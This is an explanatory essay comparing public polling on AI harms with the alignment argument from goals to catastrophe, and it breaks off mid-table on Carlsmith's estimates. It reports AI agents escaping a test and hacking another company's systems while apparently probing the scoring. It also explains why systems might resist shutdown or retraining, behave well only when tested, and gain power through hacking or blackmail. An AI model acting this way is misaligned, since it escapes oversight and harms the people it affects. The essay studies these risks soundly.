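# Public intuitions about AI harm compared with technical arguments for catastrophic risk

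## What an argument that AI will cause harm has to explain

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do serious harm, and so do some of the researchers who build it, though mostly for different reasons. In surveys, experiments and online debates, people without training in AI express concerns about lost jobs, fading human skills, crime, surveillance and machines that nobody can control. The technical case comes mostly from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it starts from the goals that a system might acquire.

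A typical poll respondent fears what other people will do with AI. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Americans who rated the risks of AI as high gave their main reason in their own words. One man in his forties wrote that AI "can very easily be used to fake people's likeness and voice", and also mentioned stolen identities and innocent people being framed. A related fear is that AI will know everything about us. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, lists privacy and surveillance among the main concerns, along with job loss and loss of control.

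An alignment researcher would more likely say that a capable system with the wrong goal will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue compiled from 74 earlier classifications of AI risk, has a separate category for this idea. The category covers systems that act against human goals and may use manipulation or deception to gain power or spread copies of themselves.

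### Four questions

Each of these statements summarizes an argument that works only if it explains who does the harm, from what motive, by what means, and why nobody stops it. A locksmith has the means to rob most houses in town, yet few people worry about locksmiths, because they see no motive. Someone with a motive but no means can't carry out the robbery, and someone with both must still get past neighbours, alarms and police.

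"Motive" here means whatever makes a harmful act likely and not merely possible, such as greed in a thief or a badly chosen goal in software. Software can have a motive in this sense without feeling anything.

Specialists divide the subject in much the same way. Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks in their catalogue by the entity that causes them and by whether the harm is intentional (they also recorded whether it occurs before or after release). Of the risks in the earlier classifications, 42% were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, and the rest were attributed to both together or left unclear. Intentional and unintentional harms each made up 35%. These percentages count entries in lists, so they don't measure which harms are likely, but they do show that the specialist literature has no single answer to who does the harm.

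The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, breaks down the danger of losing control of AI systems in a similar way. The outcome depends on capability (what a system can do), propensity (whether it tends to use that capability against human intentions) and the environment in which people deploy it. Capability and propensity correspond to means and motive. The fourth question covers parts of both capability and environment, because a system might be able to evade monitoring, and its operators might have given it more freedom than they can supervise.

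Put to the three fears above, the questions give the following answers.

| | "People will use AI to hurt people" | "AI will know everything about us" | "A capable system with the wrong goal will seek power" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm? | Criminals, companies, governments | Left open | The AI system |
| From what motive? | Money, control, malice | Left open | Power helps with the goal, whatever the goal is |
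| By what means? | Faked voices, surveillance, hacking | Personal data | Deception, hacking, persuasion, copying itself |
| Why does nobody stop it? | Law and regulation lag behind | Left open | The system hides what it is doing or resists shutdown |

The entry about the law also comes from the public. Another Pew Research Center respondent, a man in his sixties, wrote that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI". The middle column is mostly empty because the fear about data specifies only a means of harm, and the listener has to supply the rest. The data could be misused by a thief, an insurer, a secret police force or the AI itself, and each would call for a different defence.

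### Models, agents and two kinds of data

Some of the confusion about how AI could cause harm comes from vocabulary. A *model* is the part of an AI system that learns. It is a very large network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them (the "weights") determine its output for a given input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. A *system* is the product that developers build around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to models such as GPT-5.

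An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human supervision. Developers build one by giving a model tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, plus software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and plan again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Manus AI, which can search the web, develop software and make purchases online. Tools give a model many more means of causing harm. With access to a mail account, for example, it can send a fraudulent email instead of only drafting one.

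*Training data* is the text and other material that developers use to build a model. For the leading models, it runs to billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, and the first stage of training takes weeks or months. Training produces weights, which encode patterns in the material but generally don't store the original documents. Models do memorise some of what they process, and Slattery and colleagues include leaks of memorised personal details among the risks they list.

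*Data access* refers to the files, accounts and records that a system can read while it is running, whether or not a model was trained on them. Suppose a woman described her illness on a public forum ten years ago. Her post may well have been in the training data of several models, where it and countless other posts each changed the weights very slightly. A model may now be a little better at discussing the illness without being able to say anything about her. If she then connects an AI assistant to her mailbox, the assistant can read this morning's letter from her clinic, though no model was ever trained on that letter.

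Training a model on a person's data and giving an AI system access to that data differ in ways that matter for harm. The training happened before the model's release, probably without the person's knowledge, and the developer would have to alter the model itself to undo it. Access lasts as long as the connection does, and the person can end it by withdrawing permission. Training data mostly gives a model general knowledge, including how frauds work or how software breaks, whereas access gives a system specific, current knowledge about one person or company, which is what a blackmailer would want. Someone who says that AI "has all our data" could mean either, and the statement could be roughly true in one sense and false in the other.

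Slattery and colleagues describe the same problem with the word "privacy", which they say refers to very different risks in different classifications. In some it refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, and in others to freedom from government surveillance.

Being able to read information also differs from being able to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a system's permissions (to run code, move money or open accounts, for instance) as a separate factor from its access to resources and channels such as the internet. An assistant that can read bank statements but cannot make payments might leak a secret, though it cannot empty the account unless it finds a way around its limits or a person uses the secret to do so.

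### Misuse, misalignment and catastrophe

*Misuse* is harm that people do with an AI system on purpose. The man who worried about faked voices was describing misuse. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In such cases, the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

*Misalignment* occurs when a system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. It can be undramatic and involve no malice. In one experiment that the same experts describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training because both goals produced the same behavior.

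Misuse and misalignment can overlap. A person might deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe AI ought to be free. The harm would then begin as misuse and continue without any human in charge. Many everyday failures are neither misuse nor misalignment. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent, for example, has a competence problem, and calling it misaligned would stretch the usual meaning of the term.

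*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger, and *existential risk* is the part of it that includes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The cause of a harm and its scale vary independently. The misalignment in the coin experiment harmed no one, whereas misuse could kill a great many people. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. So someone who fears misuse may be just as worried about catastrophe as someone who fears misalignment.

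### How the question reached the public

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and that 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

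The statement was deliberately short. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might "open up discussion". *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, an announcement on a discussion forum, expressed the hope of moving existential risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

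The statement gave only the stakes and answered none of the four questions. Hendrycks did describe mechanisms elsewhere. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reported an email in which he outlined "numerous pathways" to society-scale harm, including the use of AI to make bioweapons, which is misuse. But people who saw only the headline learned that eminent people feared extinction and had to work out for themselves how it might happen, which they could do as easily from a film about killer robots as from a paper on alignment.

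An incident disclosed in 2026 gave at least partial answers to all four questions. According to a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company's knowledge. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The answers were closer to the alignment researcher's than to the poll respondent's: software hacked into a company's systems in pursuit of something nobody had asked for, while the people responsible did not know.

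The incident was still far less than a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). But the possibility of an AI catastrophe was now in the news. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of the Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

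However, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of that month, 52% of respondents were still more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

### Disagreement among the experts

The science is not settled, so such a result does not show that the public has yet to catch up with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records disagreement among its contributors about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and how well existing safeguards will hold. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, and that there is too little evidence to tell whether their behaviour will develop into it. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so it does not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. That episode weakens any claim that agents cannot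 get out of a test environment, but it leaves open whether more capable systems would seek lasting power, as the technical argument requires.

Surveys of AI researchers give a similarly divided picture. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier polling, and in the largest survey of researchers it covers, respondents gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The review also includes a comparison of US voters with AI experts, in which voters rated societal-scale risks as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did.

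The worries also don't divide neatly into lay and expert ones. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 US adults with interviews of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. Loss of personal privacy was the second most common theme among the influential figures, just behind jobs. Many people on that list are executives, artists or policy advisers, so the interviews are not a survey of alignment researchers, but they are evidence against treating the fear about data as a sign of ignorance. A respondent who worries more about criminals with AI than about AI itself may be missing a step in the technical argument, or may doubt a step that some researchers also doubt.

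## What surveys find that people fear, and how the question changes the answer

Between 13 September and 13 October 2026, pollsters asked Americans about harm from AI in at least six national surveys. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower development, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still in the news. Depending on the survey, about a third or nearly three quarters of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, and much of that gap comes from differences in the questions.

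### Four totals for one fear

The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Less than two weeks earlier, a poll for the news site Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos gave people a list of possible consequences of AI, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In an early-summer survey of registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

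| Pollster | Dates (2026) and sample | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
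| Ipsos, for ABC and The Washington Post | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, as one item in a list | 33% high |
| The Argument, a magazine | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The three autumn polls nearly agree if we count only the strongest answers. In one, 38% were very concerned; in another, 37% called the risk almost certain or significant; and in the third, 33% called it high. The rest of the Quinnipiac and Politico totals comes from people who chose milder answers, and including those answers can nearly double a headline figure. Some of the agreement among the strongest answers may be luck, since nobody knows whether "very concerned" and "high risk" express the same degree of belief.

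How concerned people are about extinction also differs from how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might be very concerned, while someone who puts it at 30% might rarely think about it. Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that people answering a similar question from the polling company YouGov could have taken "concerned" to mean how probable extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

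The phrase "moderate risk" is no clearer, because someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 15% could reasonably call the risk moderate, significant or, given what is at stake, high. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

Questions about priorities can also make fear look more widespread than it is, because people can think it important to prevent something without expecting it to happen. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, AP reported. About as many gave the same priority to protecting workers. A more direct sign of unease in that poll is that 64% thought AI was developing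 too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

### People using AI, or AI acting by itself

When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked people to choose between the dangers of human misuse of AI and autonomous AI agents, 52% chose misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

A forced choice like this ranks fears but doesn't measure how strong each one is. A woman who rates her fear of criminals with AI at nine out of ten and her fear of rogue agents at eight is counted only in the 52%. The share of Americans who fear autonomous AI is therefore probably much larger than the 33% who chose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) supports this reading. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for it on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use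 the models to harm others. The order is the same as in Quinnipiac's poll, but here a majority reported each fear.

People with different beliefs could give the same ranking. One respondent might think that software can't have motives, or that it might but only decades from now. Another might expect rogue AI fairly soon and still trust it more than some governments. The choice also excludes cases that mix misuse and misalignment.

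The most common fear in ABC's October list was "AI hacking secure computer systems", which 73% saw as a high risk. That could mean a gang using a chatbot to break into a bank, which is misuse, or agents acting as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, which is closer to misalignment. We can't tell from the 73% how many people had each in mind.

### Picking from a list and answering unprompted

How the question was asked already made a large difference in 2023, when few people had heard an argument that AI could cause human extinction. That year, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In the same period, Rethink Priorities had respondents pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and an estimated 4% chose AI. Nuclear war (42%), pandemics (8%), climate change and asteroids all ranked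 higher.

Although 46% were concerned about AI, only 4% ranked it above the other threats. These results are compatible because someone can worry about five dangers and still name only one as the worst. With nuclear weapons on the list, even a fairly serious worry about AI could go unrecorded, so the 4% would be a poor estimate of how many people took the idea seriously.

Adding a deadline also changes the answers. YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% answered very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods and estimated that 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The scales were slightly different, so the deadline may not account for the whole drop. But a question without a deadline includes extinction centuries from now, so people who answer "likely" may not expect anything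 to happen in their lifetimes.

In all these polls the pollster brought up AI. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults, without mentioning AI, to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. It sorted the answers into categories using a language model and checked the sorting by hand. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI or robots. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such threats, had earlier asked a similar open question and found that about 7% of people in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands mentioned AI.

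When YouGov gave the British public a list of causes of extinction in 2023 and let people choose up to three, around 17% chose AI. That is nearly twice the unprompted share, even though people picked fewer items from the list than they wrote down for the open question. Climate change fell from 58% unprompted to 38% on the list. Rethink Priorities offered two explanations for AI's higher share but could not decide between them. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, or they may think of it and leave it out for fear of looking silly.

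The second explanation is probably weaker now that heads of AI companies give the same warning in public. An open question repeated today might well produce a higher figure than 9%, but we can't know that from the 2024 survey. In August 2025, YouGov again let respondents pick up to three items from a list, and nuclear war was still at the top, chosen by 55% of 1,128 US adult citizens (YouGov, 2025).

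### Middle options, and harm to whom

Some people asked whether AI does more harm or more good will want to say that it does about as much of each. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% expected more good and 13% gave no opinion. Gallup (2026) included equal amounts of harm and good as an answer, and 52% chose it, while only 39% said more harm and 9% said more good.

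Two Ipsos polls also differed in how many people took a side. In the October survey for ABC and The Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, leaving almost nobody undecided. In the September survey for Reuters, reported by The Straits Times, 39% saw a negative impact on society, 11% saw a positive one, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

In both pairs, the favourable share falls more than the unfavourable share when people are offered another answer. It falls by 25 points compared with 14 in the first pair, and by 31 compared with 18 in the second. The wording differed in other ways, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that many Americans who call AI good when made to choose hold that view weakly. ABC's figures fit this, since 17% said AI was extremely bad for society and only 2% said extremely good.

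How a survey describes AI before asking a question may also change the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of respondents expected more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities survey a few months later, 48% did. Its researchers were not sure why, but they suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine a hostile machine with a will of its own. Adding a condition to the question may also affect the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about serious harm "without proper safeguards", and half of respondents called it very likely. Someone who expects good safeguards could give that answer without being worried.

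Answers also depend on whose harm the question is about. In ABC's poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 49% thought it was bad for themselves. The gap was wider in a smaller study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning. In *Study Report*, Travis M. writes that 55% of participants reported high concern about the effects on society, compared with 35% for their own lives. Of the participants, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a related gap among 2,519 adults in October 2025, with 48.6% considering AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% considering it so for the average American.

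Extinction would include oneself, so people who took it seriously might be expected to report about as much concern for themselves as for others. But many other worries about AI are about someone else. A retired man has no job to lose to AI but may still worry about his grandchildren's jobs. The gap between people's concern for others and for themselves could also come from news coverage, which tells them about victims they will never meet.

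### Never smarter than us, yet beyond control

One set of answers looks like a plain contradiction. In October 2025, YouGov asked Americans for Yahoo how likely they considered five statements about the future of AI. The survey, published as Yahoo/YouGov (2025), covered 1,770 adults between 23 and 27 October and had a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the shares who answered "somewhat likely" or "very likely":

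- AI will continue to improve but will never surpass human intelligence: 61%
- AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can: 64%
- AI will become advanced enough to help us solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change: 60%
- AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it: 63%
- AI will destroy humanity: 53%

At least 24% of respondents must have accepted both the first statement and the fourth. Out of every 100 respondents, 61 accepted the first and 63 expected a loss of control. Even if all 39 who did not accept the first were among those 63, the other 24 must have accepted both. In general, if shares *a* and *b* of a group accept two statements, the overlap is at least *a* + *b* − 100%.

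The smallest possible overlap between the two answers is 24%, and the largest is 61%. If the answers were independent, the overlap would be about 38% (0.61 × 0.63). If sampling error had made both shares too high by the full margin, the minimum would be about 18%. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will destroy humanity.

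Part of the explanation is probably agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. All five shares lie between 53% and 64%, although one statement is reassuring, one is hopeful and two are alarming. We would expect this pattern if a fair number of people were inclined to call almost anything likely.

This result can be roughly checked against a separate YouGov survey with the reverse wording, which asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people eventually. In that survey, 13% said it already was, 25% said very likely and 22% said somewhat likely, a total of 60%. About the same share of Americans answered the other question by saying that AI probably never would. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 21% would have accepted two opposite claims. The surveys used different samples at different times, so a real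 change of opinion could explain some of the difference. But the change would have to be big, because Rethink Priorities had already found in 2023 that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people.

Agreement bias can't fully explain these results. The 40-point gap between hacking and extinction in ABC's poll shows that people distinguish between risks when they go through a list. And someone could accept both Yahoo statements without being careless, because their terms are vague.

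"Somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning. A man who gives a 40% chance to AI never surpassing us and a 40% chance to AI escaping control might call each of them somewhat likely, and his numbers are consistent. "Human intelligence" is also open to interpretation. If it includes judgement, humour or moral sense, a machine could fall short of it forever and still be very good at breaking into computers. Nor does a system have to be smarter than people to be out of control, as anyone who has tried to remove a computer virus knows. (The fourth statement did specify that AI would be too "intellectually advanced" to control, so this last reading stretches it a little.)

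Jerry Hildenbrand's *Android Central* column is a real example. He would have answered mostly as the majority did, even though he insists that machinery is not intelligent, because he blames people for the harm. In his account, scammers and propagandists use AI to wear society down until nobody can trust what they see, and no killer robots are necessary. A pollster would record him as someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity, although the threat he describes is entirely misuse.

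We don't know how many of the 24% had worked out something like this and how many just said "likely" five times. Even so, the size of the overlap is a reason to be cautious about the 53%, which came from the same people answering in the same format a few statements later.

Pollsters can reduce agreement bias by putting both sides into the question. Russian Field, a Moscow research company, did this in an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults, conducted with the magazine *Naked Science* on 3–6 November 2026. It asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were more likely to be well founded or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called them definitely well founded and 41% probably well founded. The newspaper describes the total as over 60%, but its own figures add up to 59%. Another 31% thought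 the fears exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to say.

So, at least in Russia, the fear of losing control persists even when the question makes the opposite view equally easy to choose. However, calling a fear well founded is a milder claim than expecting the event. Among Russians over 60, 68% considered the fears well founded, compared with 49% of those under 30. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports the opposite age pattern in the AP-NORC poll: 70% of Americans under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. The questions are too different to prove that young people in the two countries disagree, but a general rule that older people fear technology more would not fit both results.

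### What people bring up themselves

In October 2025, the Clearer Thinking researchers collected concerns about AI that people had expressed online and added some from their own experience, for a total of 16. They then asked 403 Americans to rate each one from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples.

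Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, and the use of AI for authoritarian control third. In all three, people or governments use AI to do harm. Job losses ranked fourth. Superintelligence, which the researchers defined as AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, was one of the 16 items but did not reach the top group. The possibility that AI might suffer came last by a clear margin and was the only item with an average rating below "somewhat concerned".

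The ranking depends on which concerns the survey lists. Privacy had no entry of its own, though surveillance appeared under authoritarian control. In another survey, YouGov found that 83% were concerned about technology's effect on privacy. The researchers noted that the list also omitted concerns that had become more prominent during the study, including the environmental harm from data centres and the danger of a financial bubble.

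How closely the answers went together may be more revealing than the ranking. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind many answers, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation. A person who is very worried about fake videos is therefore probably also fairly worried about job losses and killer drones. Some of this may come from how individuals use a rating scale, since people who are equally worried can choose different ratings. But it also suggests that people have a general attitude to AI and draw on it when a pollster asks about a danger they have never considered. Someone who answers "very concerned" about extinction might then be expressing little more than a dislike of the technology.

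In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold 1,184 conversations with members of its US panel. The interviewer first asked what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then adapted up to a dozen questions to their replies. YouGov grouped the replies into 13 themes. The most common, in 63% of interviews, was the usefulness of AI in everyday life. Corporate responsibility came up in 32%, jobs in 29%, privacy and surveillance in 21%, and long-term existential risk in 20%.

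These people had chosen to chat with an AI about AI, so they were probably more comfortable with it than most, and YouGov does not present them as representative. The opening prompt also steered them towards companies, which may have moved corporate responsibility up the list. Even so, a fifth of them raised the largest danger, which the opening prompt did not mention. Those roughly 240 people mentioned it 1,383 times, or almost six times each on average.

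The theme is broader than its name, though, because it includes AI changing who holds power and AI becoming a weapon, as well as AI escaping human control. YouGov illustrated it with a quotation from a man over 55 who expected AI to affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. He may have been thinking of catastrophe, but an optimist could have said the same thing.

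### Direction, priority and blame

Polls are more reliable when the same pollster repeats the same question, and only repeated polls can show whether opinion has changed. YouGov (2025) found more concern about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year. The share in Gallup's series who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level of 40%. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life hardly moved between March and September 2026, despite a summer of news about escaped agents. Concern may have grown about the danger to humanity but not about harm in daily life.

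How much a fear matters to people depends on what else they fear. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears asked 1,221 adults about AI in April 2026, and 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, that was the third most common fear, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. AI harming the economy came seventh.

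Yet only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll placed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely and still left AI out of their top two. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% also left AI out, only about 2% of voters thought it likely and put AI in their top two. Rounding could shift that by a point or so, but most of the 6% must have had some other harm in mind. According to Jain's headline, the voters who expect extinction but left AI out don't care, but the poll doesn't show that. They may think that no candidate on the ballot would change the risk.

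Polls find widespread distrust of AI companies, even with quite different wording. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Reuters poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage the replacement of human workers, and the same share said the companies were trying to encourage more power for themselves. But 71% also said the companies were trying to bring about scientific and medical advances, so the answers were not simply hostile. Politicians do little better, as 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, and 39% trusted neither party with it.

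It is much less clear whether knowledge makes people more worried. The Future of Life Institute found that people who scored higher on knowledge of current AI recognised its risks more readily. Clearer Thinking found no relation between concern and how much people said they knew. In Chapman's survey, 46% of people who used AI every week feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The surveys measured tested knowledge, self-rated knowledge and frequency of use respectively, and people who already distrust AI may avoid it, so these results don't show that learning about AI makes people more or less worried.

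The totals don't show how respondents reached their answers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told AP that his main concern was jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. He then brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. An alignment researcher might choose the same answers as Theusch, and either could answer every question quoted above without explaining why an AI system would turn against people or how it would succeed.

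## The technical argument from goals to catastrophe

Theusch used *Terminator* to picture machines turning on people. Alignment researchers use an argument about goals that doesn't depend on robots or hostility. Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that a system with a harmless goal could still do harm, because advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will appear unless designers counteract them. The common reply that machines have no drives uses the word in another sense.

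Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): that intelligence does not determine goals, and that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. With those claims included, the argument has five premises:

1. Capable AI systems will be goal-directed.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Training may give a system goals that its makers did not intend.
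4. For most goals, it helps to survive, to have resources and to be free from interference (instrumental convergence).
5. A capable enough system could get these things at people's expense, on a scale that people could not reverse.

The conclusion is that building such systems could permanently end human control. A person can accept any four of these premises and still reject the conclusion.

### What the premises claim

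The argument applies only to systems that have goals in a much stronger sense than a thermostat does. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limited his version to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

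Carlsmith expected such systems mainly because they would be useful. He also thought that common training methods might favour them, or that planning might emerge as a by-product of sophistication. He would have been substantially reassured if systems without these properties turned out to do the same work equally well. There is less reason for that reassurance now that developers sell agents that plan and act over many steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that knows this could limit its good behaviour to the times when its developers are testing it.

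According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise enough to be kind. In Bostrom's later wording, which Carlsmith quotes, almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with any final goal". Carlsmith's example is suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. A more intelligent program would get better at losing, but would not come to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to give up chess and reduce poverty.

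The words "in principle" limit the thesis a good deal. Intelligence and decent goals might still go together in the systems that people build, a point that Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. Similarly, most books in a shop make sense even though most possible books are gibberish, because of how people write and choose them. So the thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee decent goals, but it doesn't show that any real system will have a bad one.

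Training can give an AI system a goal its developers did not intend. The agent that ran to the coin's old position had learned such a goal and pursued it competently. Carlsmith compares such a system to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. He expects unintended goals because machine learning developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing or understanding the goals that produce the score.

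Most unintended goals would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. People in the other town might die, but the harm would stop there. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it.

Instrumental convergence is the reason to expect that kind of behaviour. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no interest in its own survival. Bostrom, following Omohundro, argued that greater cognitive ability, better technology, more resources and protection of the goal itself would also help with almost any goal. A system that expects developers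 to change its goal can expect to stop pursuing the current one, so it has a reason to resist retraining as well as shutdown.

OpenAI observed a rudimentary case when it trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated room with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but offered no reward for touching the objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith is unsure how much planning was involved, but the example shows that a system can learn to acquire resources without being directly rewarded for it.

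A system may have a reason to harm people without hating them, if they compete with it for resources or threaten its goal. To gain lasting control, it would also have to overcome their resistance. Carlsmith lists means such as hacking, bribery, blackmail and selling valuable services. He also thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power in response to accidents. Containment would be harder if AI improved very quickly, or if systems behaved well until openly resisting people was worth the risk.

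### Putting numbers on the steps

Carlsmith divided the argument a little differently, into six steps, and estimated how likely each was by 2070 if all the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
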